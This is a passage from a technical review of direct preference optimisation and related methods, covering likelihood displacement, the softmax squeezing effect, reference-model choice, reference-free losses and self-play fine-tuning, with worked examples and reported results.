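The derivation assumes that training can set each hidden embedding freely, and it replaces a set of coefficients with 1 because most of them turned out to be positive. Even with these simplifications, the CHES score was predictive when Razin and colleagues tested it. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups that probability rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict these results, and neither did the similarity of the two responses' final hidden embeddings.

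### Refusals that turned into compliance

Razin and colleagues then looked for a case where displacement would do visible harm. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, and a judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained each model with DPO on 85 per cent of its own pairs.

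On those training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8. The rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out test prompts. The data rewarded only refusal, so this was not the loss of caution that training for helpfulness often causes.

Refusal rates may have dropped because, for over 70 per cent of prompts, both answers were refusals, so training mostly pushed down one refusal in favour of another, much as with "No" and "Never". Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals both tended to have high CHES scores, even after correcting for length. When Razin and colleagues trained on either kind alone, refusal rates dropped as they had on the full dataset.

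Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores reversed the result, making the models refuse more often than before training. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Discarding so much data suits a narrow task where new pairs cost little, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether it would help with general instruction following. Training on another dataset, with human-labelled answers from a variety of models, caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals, which supports their broader advice to collect pairs whose responses differ clearly.

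### The squeezing effect

The squeezing effect needs no resemblance between responses. Ren and his supervisor Danica Sutherland identified it in a study of how fine-tuning changes language models, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, places it in a wider theory of how one training example affects a model's other predictions. The cause is the softmax function. If z is the list of logits, the log-probability of output k is

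log p(k) = z(k) − log Σ exp z(j)

Its derivative with respect to its own logit is 1 − p(k), and with respect to any other logit z(i) it is −p(i). A gradient step of size η that pushes output k down therefore makes these changes:

z(k) ← z(k) − η · (1 − p(k))

z(i) ← z(i) + η · p(i), for every other output i

Every other logit rises in proportion to that output's current probability, so the favourite's rises most. With a step size of 1, pushing down the least likely of four outputs gives:

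| Output | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| Unmentioned | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| Unmentioned | 0.0999 | +0.0999 | 0.06 |
| Rejected | 0.0001 | −0.9999 | 0.00002 |

The rejected output had a probability of only 0.0001, but the most likely output gained 0.10. Nearly all of that gain came from the two outputs in the middle, which appeared in no training pair. After two more steps, the most likely output has a probability of 0.95, and the middle two have 0.04 and 0.015.

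This result occurs only when the rejected output is already unlikely. For a small step, another output gains only if its probability exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities minus the rejected output's own probability. In the example this threshold is 0.54, and only the favourite is above it. If the four outputs start at 0.25 each, the threshold is zero, and pushing one down raises the other three equally. Pushing down the favourite lowers it from 0.70 to 0.59 and raises everything else, which makes the distribution flatter. *Gradient-Gated DPO* shows that the effect depends on the rejected output in the same way in a simple logistic regression with 50 and with 1,000 classes, so it requires neither text nor a deep network.

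Razin and colleagues dispute Ren and Sutherland's suggestion that squeezing is what makes chosen responses less likely. A DPO step pushes the chosen output up as well as the rejected output down. In the simple setting above, where the hidden embedding stays fixed, the two pushes partly cancel, so only the chosen and rejected logits change. If the output at 0.20 is the chosen one and its logit rises by 1 while the rejected one's falls by 1, its probability rises to 0.40 and the favourite's falls to 0.52. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen output can never lose probability in this setting.

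That settles the question for one-token answers with fixed embeddings, but squeezing is more possible in longer responses. The upward and downward pushes cancel only if they act on the same set of next-token probabilities. Once the two responses diverge, their contexts differ, so no upward push directly offsets the downward push on the rest of the rejected response. Squeezing can sharpen the predictions there, and shared parameters could carry the change into other contexts. This argument would reconcile the two accounts, but it is not a proof.

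Measurements in *Gradient-Gated DPO* show what such sharpening might look like. They come from Pythia-410M, a small open model, trained for five or six passes over dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.90 on average and that of rejected ones by 26.35. The model's own most likely output gained 5.85, making it about 350 times more likely. Unrelated responses lost about 25 or 28 (the paper gives both figures). The fall in chosen responses varied a great deal between models, and size alone evidently does not determine it. On the same dialogues, it was 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback LLaMA-7B's chosen responses rose by 1.13.

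Squeezing may also explain the repetitive text that models sometimes produce after long DPO training. When one token has most of the probability at every step, random sampling almost always picks it, and language models that always pick the most likely token often fall into loops. Ren gives two examples of degenerate output and likens them to the degeneration that Holtzman and colleagues described in 2020. *Gradient-Gated DPO* measured probabilities but not repetition, so its results are consistent with this explanation but are not a test of it.

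### The 3D-properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) describe three effects of DPO training in *3D-Properties*: a drastic drop in the likelihood of rejected responses, a degradation into merely suppressing them, and a dispersion of probability to unseen responses. They explain these effects using the derivatives of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The derivative for the rejected response is larger by a factor of π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x), which is 400 when the chosen response has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.001. If β is below 1, the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit as that response's probability approaches zero, while the derivative for the chosen response vanishes.

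This imbalance is less important than it looks. Training changes a network's logits, and the resulting change in an output's probability is proportional to that probability. The rejected response's tiny probability therefore cancels the loss's large derivative with respect to it. In terms of log-probabilities, the DPO gradient is equally large for both responses. The pattern that Yan and colleagues describe may well be real, but it needs another explanation, such as shared representations or squeezing.

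The pattern also appears in a toy model, a three-layer network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Eight of the responses occur in the preference data and two do not. The chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it as training continued, while the two unseen responses gained. The effect was mildest when all eight responses in the data started with a fairly high probability, 0.12 each, to imitate responses written by the policy. It was worse when some of them started at only 0.02, to imitate text from another source.

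Yan and colleagues then trained two Baichuan2 models on maths problems, using four combinations of sources for the chosen and rejected responses. For the policy's own pairs, the model attempted each problem eight times, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst attempts. Outside chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and outside rejected responses came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model. The table shows the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

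| Chosen from | Rejected from | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Policy | Policy | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset | Policy | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Policy | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Pairs from the policy gave the best result for both models and the slowest fall in the rejected responses' likelihood. The smaller model's results fit the account well, but the larger model's fit less well because pairs with both responses from outside the policy came second. The sources also differ in quality and style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a low starting probability.

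Sampling the pairs from the policy does not always prevent the problem either. The pairs in the refusal experiment also came from the policy, yet Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost more than half of its refusals. The two mechanisms suggest why this result differs from that of the maths experiment. A response that the policy has just written is rarely very unlikely, which limits squeezing. But two samples from the same policy are often nearly identical, which makes displacement through shared representations more likely. In the maths experiment, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight attempts, and Yan and colleagues dropped problems where all attempts were equally good or bad, so the two responses should have differed in substance.

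### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of some text. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, note that when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, GRPO contrasts good and bad answers much as DPO does. They argue that squeezing then concentrates probability on a few familiar solutions and keeps the model from finding new ones.

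Their main evidence is Pass@128, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. After GRPO on 3,000 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell on four of five sets of olympiad-level problems, in one case from 40 to 23.3. But the 7-billion-parameter version improved on all five, including a rise from 43.3 to 70 on one set. Huo and colleagues suspect that the smaller model starts with a sharper distribution, which squeezing then sharpens further. The scores move in steps of 3.3 points, or one problem in 30, so small differences are weak evidence.

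Squeezing would produce this kind of loss, but other causes could too, and Pass@128 does not show where the probability went. Squeezing may also be weaker here than in DPO on stored pairs, because GRPO pushes down only text that the model has just sampled, and any given very unlikely token is rarely sampled. Still, long reasoning traces contain thousands of tokens, so they will include some very unlikely ones.

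Huo and colleagues propose alternating GRPO with short phases in which the model is trained to imitate its own earlier answers, especially those to which it assigned low probability. With 3,000 training questions, this raised the smaller model's Pass@128 on one problem set from 53.3 under GRPO to 63.3. Their results do not support their claim that the method consistently outperforms all others. For the larger model trained on 5,000 questions, the score on the 2024 AIME fell from 73.3 under GRPO to 63.3, and the average success rate of a single attempt fell from 17.4 to 8.9 per cent.

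Ren's thesis also discusses a related problem in GRPO, which it calls "lazy likelihood displacement". It identifies tokens in wrong answers that training should not penalise, and reports that a method based on this raised the average maths scores of several Qwen2.5 models.

### When a fall is harmless

Even if all these measurements are correct, a fall in the chosen response's probability may do little harm when other good answers become more likely, as the experiments by Asadi and colleagues suggest. Razin and colleagues accept much of this argument. DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions, which suggests to them that displacement is often benign for instruction following and needs no repair.

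The defence is strongest when a prompt has many good answers. A maths problem has few correct solutions, so, as Razin and colleagues observe, almost any displacement does harm, and several earlier studies found that DPO lowered scores on maths and reasoning. But probability can move to bad answers even when there are many good ones. In the refusal experiment, any refusal would have been acceptable, yet probability still moved to compliance.

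A fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore weak evidence of harm by itself, and one has to check which outputs gained probability. The same caution applies to the Pythia figures. Text unrelated to the prompt should be unlikely, so a drop in its probability is not obviously harmful. The rise in the probability of the model's most likely output is more informative, but whether it is good or bad depends on the quality of that output.

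### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair adds a likelihood term to the loss:

DPO loss − γ · log π(y⁺|x)

This term, the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, raises the chosen response's probability with a constant strength γ, whereas the DPO weight shrinks as the margin grows. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusal rates but raised them less than filtering did. But it also makes the model imitate the chosen responses, whether or not it could write something better. That could undermine a recipe like Olmo 3's, which relies on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses because imitation did harm.

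DPO-Positive, a variant that Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. This avoids constantly training the model to imitate the chosen response, but it penalizes harmless drops in probability as well as harmful ones. It also does not specify how the probabilities of other responses should change.

Other repairs weaken the push on the rejected response. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply its implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1. In the formula for a single step, the bracket becomes

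‖g⁺‖² − f · g⁺·g⁻

so a smaller f helps the chosen response whenever the two gradients point in similar directions. Yang and colleagues found such an overlap in 71.4 per cent of UltraFeedback test pairs with a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B. That is not surprising, given that in one of their examples from the dataset the chosen and rejected responses both read "Female." The price is a smaller margin, and the model ranks fewer pairs correctly. They recommend keeping f close to 1, and report better results than DPO on MT-Bench. If the gradients point in opposite directions, weakening the push on the rejected response takes away some of the chosen response's gain.

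Yan and colleagues propose a similar change, Flex-DPO, which gives the chosen and rejected responses separate values of β. They kept β at 0.1 for the chosen response and gradually lowered it for the rejected one. On a test of writing poems to a strict form, lowering it below about 0.08 brought no consistent improvement. They warn that lowering it too far turns preference learning into something like supervised fine-tuning and harms generalisation.

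Both methods treat all pairs alike, although squeezing is worst when the rejected response is already very unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* instead multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate that depends on the response's current probability:

gate = σ(50 · (s − 0.10))

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens. When s is 0.15, the gate is 0.92 and the loss is close to ordinary DPO. When s is 0.05, the gate is 0.08 and training nearly stops lowering the rejected response's probability. Each update treats the gate as a constant, so training cannot reduce the loss by changing the gate. A second version replaces the mean with the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, so a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise ordinary response can lower the gate.

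The gate also strengthens the push on the chosen response. Under plain DPO, a collapsing rejected response widens the margin and so lowers the weight on the pair, which the gate prevents. In the worked pair from the first section, the log-ratios are −5 and −18. Suppose the rejected response has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −60, which gives an s of 0.05 and a gate of 0.075. The rejected log-ratio then counts as −1.35, the margin drops from 1.3 to −0.36, and the weight on the pair rises from 0.21 to 0.59. As a result, the push on the chosen response nearly triples, while the push on the rejected one falls to about a fifth of what it was.

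The paper compares several methods on Pythia-410M, with these average changes in log-probability:

| Method | Margin before β | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO, mean | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
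| Gated DPO, tenth percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Ren and Sutherland's extended supervised fine-tuning, which adds data to the stage before DPO, did not help the chosen responses here. DPO-Shift also made little difference, though a smaller f might have done more. Cal-DPO, which ties each implicit reward to a fixed target, did nearly as well as the gate, and IPO, which sets a finite target for the margin, removed most of the fall in the chosen responses' probability. Limiting the margin may therefore account for much of the benefit, with the gate adding a little more.

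Gated training produces a margin about 40 per cent smaller than DPO's, and its threshold has to suit the model and the data. With a threshold of 0.03 after extended fine-tuning, the gate hardly engaged and chosen responses still lost 5.42. When the gate is nearly closed, the remaining loss mostly raises the probability of the chosen response, so the method becomes close to imitation, as Flex-DPO does at low values of β. The evidence that gating improves the text itself is weak. On 30 UltraFeedback prompts, with GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 as judges, gated models won between 52.0 and 68.7 per cent of comparisons with ungated ones, and with so few prompts the lower figure is hardly different from a tie.

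## The same preference pair under a different reference

The repairs in the previous section change the loss but keep the same reference model. Changing the reference can alter a preference pair's effect on training just as much. Under DPO, the policy only has to make the chosen response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it is under the reference. The rejected response can still be the more likely of the two.

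### A target set by the reference

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* splits the DPO margin into a part that training changes and a part that stays constant for each pair:

m = β · log[π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x)] − β · log[ref(y⁺|x)/ref(y⁻|x)]

The first logarithm is the policy's gap between the two responses, and the second is the reference's. Both are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, and a gap is negative if the model gives the rejected response a higher probability.

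Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy's gap is −5, so the policy assigns the rejected response about 148 times the probability of the chosen one. The table shows the same policy and pair under four references.

| Reference's gap | Margin | Loss | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.18 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.62 |
| +20 | −2.5 | 2.579 | 0.92 |

With a reference gap of −20, the pair counts as largely learned, although the policy still ranks the two responses in the wrong order. If training continued until the policy gave them equal probability, the weight would fall to 0.12.

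Whether this is a fault depends on what the policy should do. If four out of five raters prefer the chosen response, the optimal gap under the RLHF objective is −20 + 1.39/0.1, or −6.1, so a policy at −5 has already gone slightly too far. The optimal policy would rank the chosen response first only if more than 88 per cent of raters preferred it.

The target also depends on how confident the reference is. Squaring its probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one leaves its ranking unchanged but doubles a gap of −20 to −40. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, therefore gives the reference's gap its own coefficient, γ, in place of β. Setting γ to zero removes the reference, and setting it above β shifts the weight to pairs that the reference already ranks correctly. For example, if β is 0.1, γ is 0.2 and the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the loss initially gives a weight of 0.12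 to a pair with a gap of −20 and 0.88 to one with a gap of +20. Cho finds this a weird way to regularise. Ordinary DPO uses a logistic loss, which starts with a weight of 0.5 on every pair, so his claim that it learns very little at the start is true only of the hinge loss he uses for his analysis.

### Premature satisfaction

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call a pair pessimistic if the reference favours the rejected response. They use "premature satisfaction" to describe how DPO's weight on such a pair fades once the policy improves on the reference, even if the policy still favours the rejected response.

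Such pessimistic pairs are common, making up about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback even under a Llama-3-8B model trained with SimPO, the reference-free method. Length probably explains some of this, because the measure sums the log-probabilities of every token in the response. At an average of −0.5 per token, 40 extra tokens in the chosen response produce a gap of −20.

The proposed correction, HyPO, replaces the reference's gap with zero whenever that gap is negative. In the worked pair, this raises the weight from 0.18 to 0.62. Pairs that the reference ranks correctly keep the ordinary DPO loss.

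In the cleanest test, DPO and HyPO were used to train the same Llama-3-8B model on the same data with the same settings. The share of evaluation pairs in which the policy assigned the chosen response a higher probability rose from 55.9 per cent under DPO to 60.4 per cent under HyPO. HyPO also won 55.9 per cent of head-to-head comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2 per cent over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a SimPO-trained reference and an extra target of 10 nats for every pair. In an ablation on two Llama-3 models, this full version beat DPO by 8.9 points on average and HyPO without the two additions beat it by 4.7, so the correction itself accounts for about half of the gain.

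Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify label noise, because the reference model sometimes ranks a pair correctly when the label is wrong. HyPO also reverses the reference model's ranking when raters are merely divided. If four out of five raters vote for the chosen response, the optimal gap for the worked pair is −6.1 under DPO but positive under HyPO.

### Reward accuracy and likelihood accuracy

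The mismatch between the two rankings had already appeared in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), for which Liu, Liu and Cohan trained Tulu-2-7B and a fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with several values of β. The table gives Tulu's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score and the percentage of validation pairs that each measure ranked correctly.

| β | By implicit reward | By likelihood | AlpacaEval 2 |
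|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0 | 43.9 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 77.3 | 46.2 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 77.8 | 48.3 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 76.6 | 53.6 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 75.8 | 60.5 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 75.0 | 68.0 | degenerate |

With β at 0.1, the usual value at the time, the implicit reward ranked 77.3 per cent of pairs correctly, but the policy's own likelihoods ranked only 46.2 per cent correctly, which is worse than chance. A smaller β narrows the difference because the weight falls more slowly. In the worked pair, a β of 0.01 gives a weight of 0.46 instead of 0.18.

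However, the model with the best likelihood accuracy produced degenerate text. Mistral showed a milder version of this pattern. When β went from 0.01 to 0.005, its likelihood accuracy rose from 60.5 to 70.4 per cent, but its score fell from 16.25 to 12.36. Ranking stored pairs by likelihood is evidently a poor guide to what a model writes, so HyPO's win rate is better evidence for the method than its higher agreement with the labels.

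Liu and colleagues attribute part of this sensitivity to a small group of tokens whose probabilities change drastically at low β. In Mistral, the end-of-text token's probability fell the most, and responses generally grew longer. The KL constraint applies to whole responses, so it does little to prevent extreme changes in the probabilities of single tokens.

### Stronger references

Liu and colleagues also tried two stronger models as the reference. These are the AlpacaEval 2 scores at the best β for each combination:

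| Reference | Mistral-7B as policy | Tulu-2-7B as policy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own starting model | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Each policy did best with a stronger reference from its own family (Tulu-2 comes from Llama 2). With the Mistral reference, Tulu-2 scored lower than it had before DPO, and it degenerated at every β of 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the policy. Two policies and two references are weak evidence for a rule about families, and they had no good way to measure similarity. The policy and reference don't seem to need the same tokenizer, since Tulu-2 and Llama 3 use different ones.

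The margin suggests why a mismatched reference could do harm. If the policy starts with a gap of −5 and an unrelated reference has a gap of −20, the pair's loss is already 0.201 before training. The weights then reflect differences between the two models as well as training progress. The gain from a good match may also be limited. Mistral-7B scored 20.25, just below its stronger reference's 20.55, so some of the improvement may come from adopting the reference's preferences.

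*Pre-DPO* (2025) avoids the compatibility problem by deriving the reference from the policy itself. It trains the policy once with DPO or SimPO, uses the result as the reference, and then runs DPO again from the original starting point. Suppose the first run raised a pair's gap from −20 to −5. In the second run, that pair starts with a margin of −1.5 and a weight of 0.82. A pair that the first run could not improve starts with a weight of 0.5, and a pair it made worse starts with a lower weight. The second run therefore concentrates on pairs that the first run improved. The paper reports gains over well-tuned DPO and SimPO without outside models or extra data. But if the first run learned a bias, such as a preference for long answers, this reweighting could reinforce it.

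### When the policy cannot express the true reward

Even a good reference leaves a problem in DPO's derivation, which assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. The implicit reward measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. DPO can therefore learn only those rewards that match a move the policy is able to make. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that it chooses the one among them that minimises

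sum over pairs of n · KL(true preference probability ‖ predicted preference probability)

where n is the number of times the dataset compares the two responses. If the policy can express the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts do not matter. If it cannot, a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another, and the counts decide which pair wins.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so the policy can make A more likely only by making B less likely. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third.

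Raters prefer A to C 73 per cent of the time, and the policy can match this only by raising θ, which pushes down B, the best response. With β at 1 and the other two pairs equally common, the minimum of the DPO loss is as follows:

| Share of comparisons between A and C | A | B (best) | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| One third | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
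| 98 per cent | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.85 |

The policy starts to favour A over B once comparisons between A and C make up more than about 65 per cent of the total. The best response then loses probability to a worse one, and the average reward soon falls below the reference's. The example assumes unlimited data on all three pairs, so noise and missing coverage do not cause this failure. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ however many comparisons each pair had, because it averages the reward over the policy's own responses.

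In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on this result, Gopalan argues that real models face the same limit, because even 13 billion parameters cannot express every function that scores all possible responses to all possible prompts. He finds it especially disturbing that, in general, nobody can predict whether a given dataset will lead to a good or a bad outcome. The argument establishes that reversals can happen, but not how often they happen in large models. The paper's analysis also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference.

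The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty discourages offsets that would change the RLHF solution. In the example, the offsets for A and B can rise together relative to C, which fits the raters' preference for A over C without raising θ.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 after DPO and 39.3 after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's large gain does not show that misspecification caused DPO's poor result, because AuxDPO's offsets could also help by absorbing mislabelled pairs.

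### Harm where the reference was already good

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that DPO and similar losses cannot improve a policy on prompts where the reference is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference was already optimal. A policy is optimal in this sense when its probabilities match people's preferences. For example, if 80 per cent of raters prefer one answer to another, the policy should be four times as likely to give the preferred answer as the other.

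Suppose two prompts each have two answers, and 80 per cent of raters prefer the first answer in both cases. The reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.80 on one prompt, which is optimal, and 0.50 on the other. The best margin depends only on the raters' preferences, so DPO multiplies the odds by the same factor, 4^(1/β), on both prompts.

| β | Good prompt (0.80 before) | Poor prompt (0.50 before) |
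|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

Setting β to 1 corrects the poor prompt exactly but overshoots on the good one. No value of β improves the poor prompt while leaving the good one unchanged. The proof covers any loss of this form, including IPO, because two prompts with the same preference probability always get the same optimal margin.

The theorem assumes one pair of responses per prompt, preferences that are never unanimous, and at least one good and one poor prompt with equal preference probabilities. DPO doesn't need the last assumption, because its best margin is zero only when raters are evenly split. The second assumption excludes the many datasets with one label per pair, but this does little to help DPO, because the reference constrains it least on such data.

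Their definition of optimality is more open to dispute. Moving the preferred answer from 0.80 to 0.94 takes the policy further from the raters' proportions but gives users the more popular answer more often. That is harmful if the aim is to preserve a range of good answers, but an improvement if the aim is a higher average reward. The theorem describes the minimum of the loss, which a real model may not reach because of early stopping and shared parameters. It also gives no lower limit on the damage, which is small in the example when β is 10.

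Hu and colleagues propose a loss called EXPO, which separates the preferences from the reference. One version minimises the average of

−log σ(log[π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x)]) + λ · KL(ref ‖ π)

On the good prompt, both terms are lowest at 0.80, so the policy stays there for any λ. On the poor prompt, the first term pulls the policy towards 0.80 and the second pulls it towards 0.50. A synthetic test with two prompts and three responses each confirmed that EXPO preserves performance on the good prompt while improving it on the poor one, and that DPO and IPO do not.

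With only one label per pair, however, EXPO cannot distinguish an 80 per cent preference from a unanimous one either, so its first term would pull the good prompt away from 0.80 too. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B's length-controlled score was 16.7 with DPO and 20.3 with a second version of EXPO, but the win rates without the length correction were nearly equal, at 14.64 and 14.62. These scores do not show whether the gain came from preserving good behaviour.

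### Training without a reference

Dropping the reference removes the need to run a second model and sets the reference gap to zero for every pair. A pair that the policy ranks wrongly then keeps a weight above one half until the ranking changes, which rules out premature satisfaction. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly get less weight. If the starting model favours the chosen response by 20 nats and β is 0.1, the weight starts at 0.12, compared with 0.5 under DPO.

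The drawback is that nothing in the loss distinguishes fluent text from gibberish. Liu and colleagues prove that removing the reference is equivalent to replacing the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a bonus for entropy, the spread of the policy's distribution. This is the same as using a reference that assigns every possible response equal probability. In their experiments with Mistral-7B, the model trained with the plain reference-free loss ranked 69.7 per cent of pairs correctly by likelihood, compared with 60.5 per cent for DPO. But it scored only 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with DPO's 16.25, and its responses were about twice as long. The loss worked best with β at 100, where training almost stops once the ranking is right, because the weight falls below 0.05 as soon as the policy favours the chosen response by 0.03 nats.

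Successful reference-free methods add some other restraint, such as SimPO's averaging over tokens or ORPO's likelihood term on the chosen response. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also lists SimPER, which compares the two responses by perplexity, another measure that averages over tokens. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, SimPO had a higher length-controlled score than DPO in all four main settings, for example 30.7 against 24.3 for a Llama-3-8B base model. On the larger Mistral-Nemo-12B, SimPO's length-controlled score was again higher, but DPO scored higher on win rate without length control and on Arena-Hard, another test of instruction following.

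Such comparisons also depend on how well researchers have tuned DPO. ORPO's score of 14.7 beat Zephyr, a DPO model trained with β at 0.1, but Liu and colleagues surpassed ORPO's score by lowering β to 0.01. Hu and colleagues add that SimPO needs special care against overfitting and should never be trained to convergence. Removing the reference also leaves the level of each probability undetermined, since the plain reference-free loss still depends only on their ratio.

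## Using the model's own samples as the rejected side

Preference losses without a reference model still need someone to judge which response is better. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), described in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024), removes that need but keeps the reference. It starts from an ordinary SFT dataset of prompts with good answers, and treats each dataset answer as chosen and an answer the model writes itself as rejected. At the start of a round, the policy, the reference and the source of the rejected answers are all the same model. This makes the first training step easy to analyse, but several later problems arise because the policy then moves away from both the reference and the model that wrote the rejected answers.

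### The algorithm

Each round of SPIN has four steps:

1. The current model writes one answer to every prompt.
2. Each of these answers becomes the rejected response in a pair, with the dataset's answer to the same prompt as the chosen one.
3. A frozen copy of the current model becomes the reference, and training minimises the loss on the pairs.
4. The trained model becomes the current model for the next round.

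If y is the dataset answer, y′ the model's own answer and πₜ the model at the start of the round, the loss for a pair is

ℓ( λ · log[π(y|x)/πₜ(y|x)] − λ · log[π(y′|x)/πₜ(y′|x)] )

When ℓ is the logistic function ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), this is the DPO loss with β = λ. Chen and colleagues also allow other decreasing convex functions, but they use the logistic one in their experiments.

### Where training stops

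The main theorem of Chen and colleagues concerns when a round no longer changes the model. It assumes that ℓ is convex, never increases and slopes downward at zero, and that some setting of the model's parameters exactly reproduces the dataset's distribution of answers. It also uses true averages, as if the dataset and samples were unlimited.

If the model already matches the data, leaving it unchanged minimises the loss for any β. Both answers in a pair then come from the same distribution, so each pair is equally likely to occur in either order. A policy that gives a margin of 1 in one order gives −1 in the other, for an average logistic loss of 0.813. The unchanged model gives a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693. Because ℓ is convex, no policy can have a lower average loss than this.

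Conversely, if the model does not match the data, the theorem guarantees only that the model can still improve for some β. A small enough β will do, but the guarantee may not cover the β used in practice.

A second theorem gives the exact optimum of a round with the logistic loss, provided that the model can represent it:

new policy ∝ πₜ · (data/πₜ)^(1/β)

With β at 1, a single round lands exactly on the data distribution. A larger β covers only part of the distance, and a smaller one overshoots. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the dataset contains the first one 80 per cent of the time, and the model starts at 50 per cent. Exact optimisation would give the first answer these probabilities:

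| β | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.998 |

Each round multiplies the remaining difference in log-odds by 1 − 1/β, so the rounds converge only if β is greater than 0.5. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1 in every round but the last, which makes the factor −9. Their models improved steadily, so training must have stopped well short of each round's optimum.

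### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral-7B already trained with SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. They then ran SPIN on 50,000 prompts from the same set. They describe the dataset's answers as human, but they also say that OpenAI's models produced the dialogues.

Over four rounds, the average score on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16. More than three quarters of the total gain came from two tests, GSM8K (school maths) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), while MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a point. DPO on 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 raised the same starting model's average to 61.31. Training the starting model for another epoch of SFT on UltraChat200k lowered its average to 57.23.

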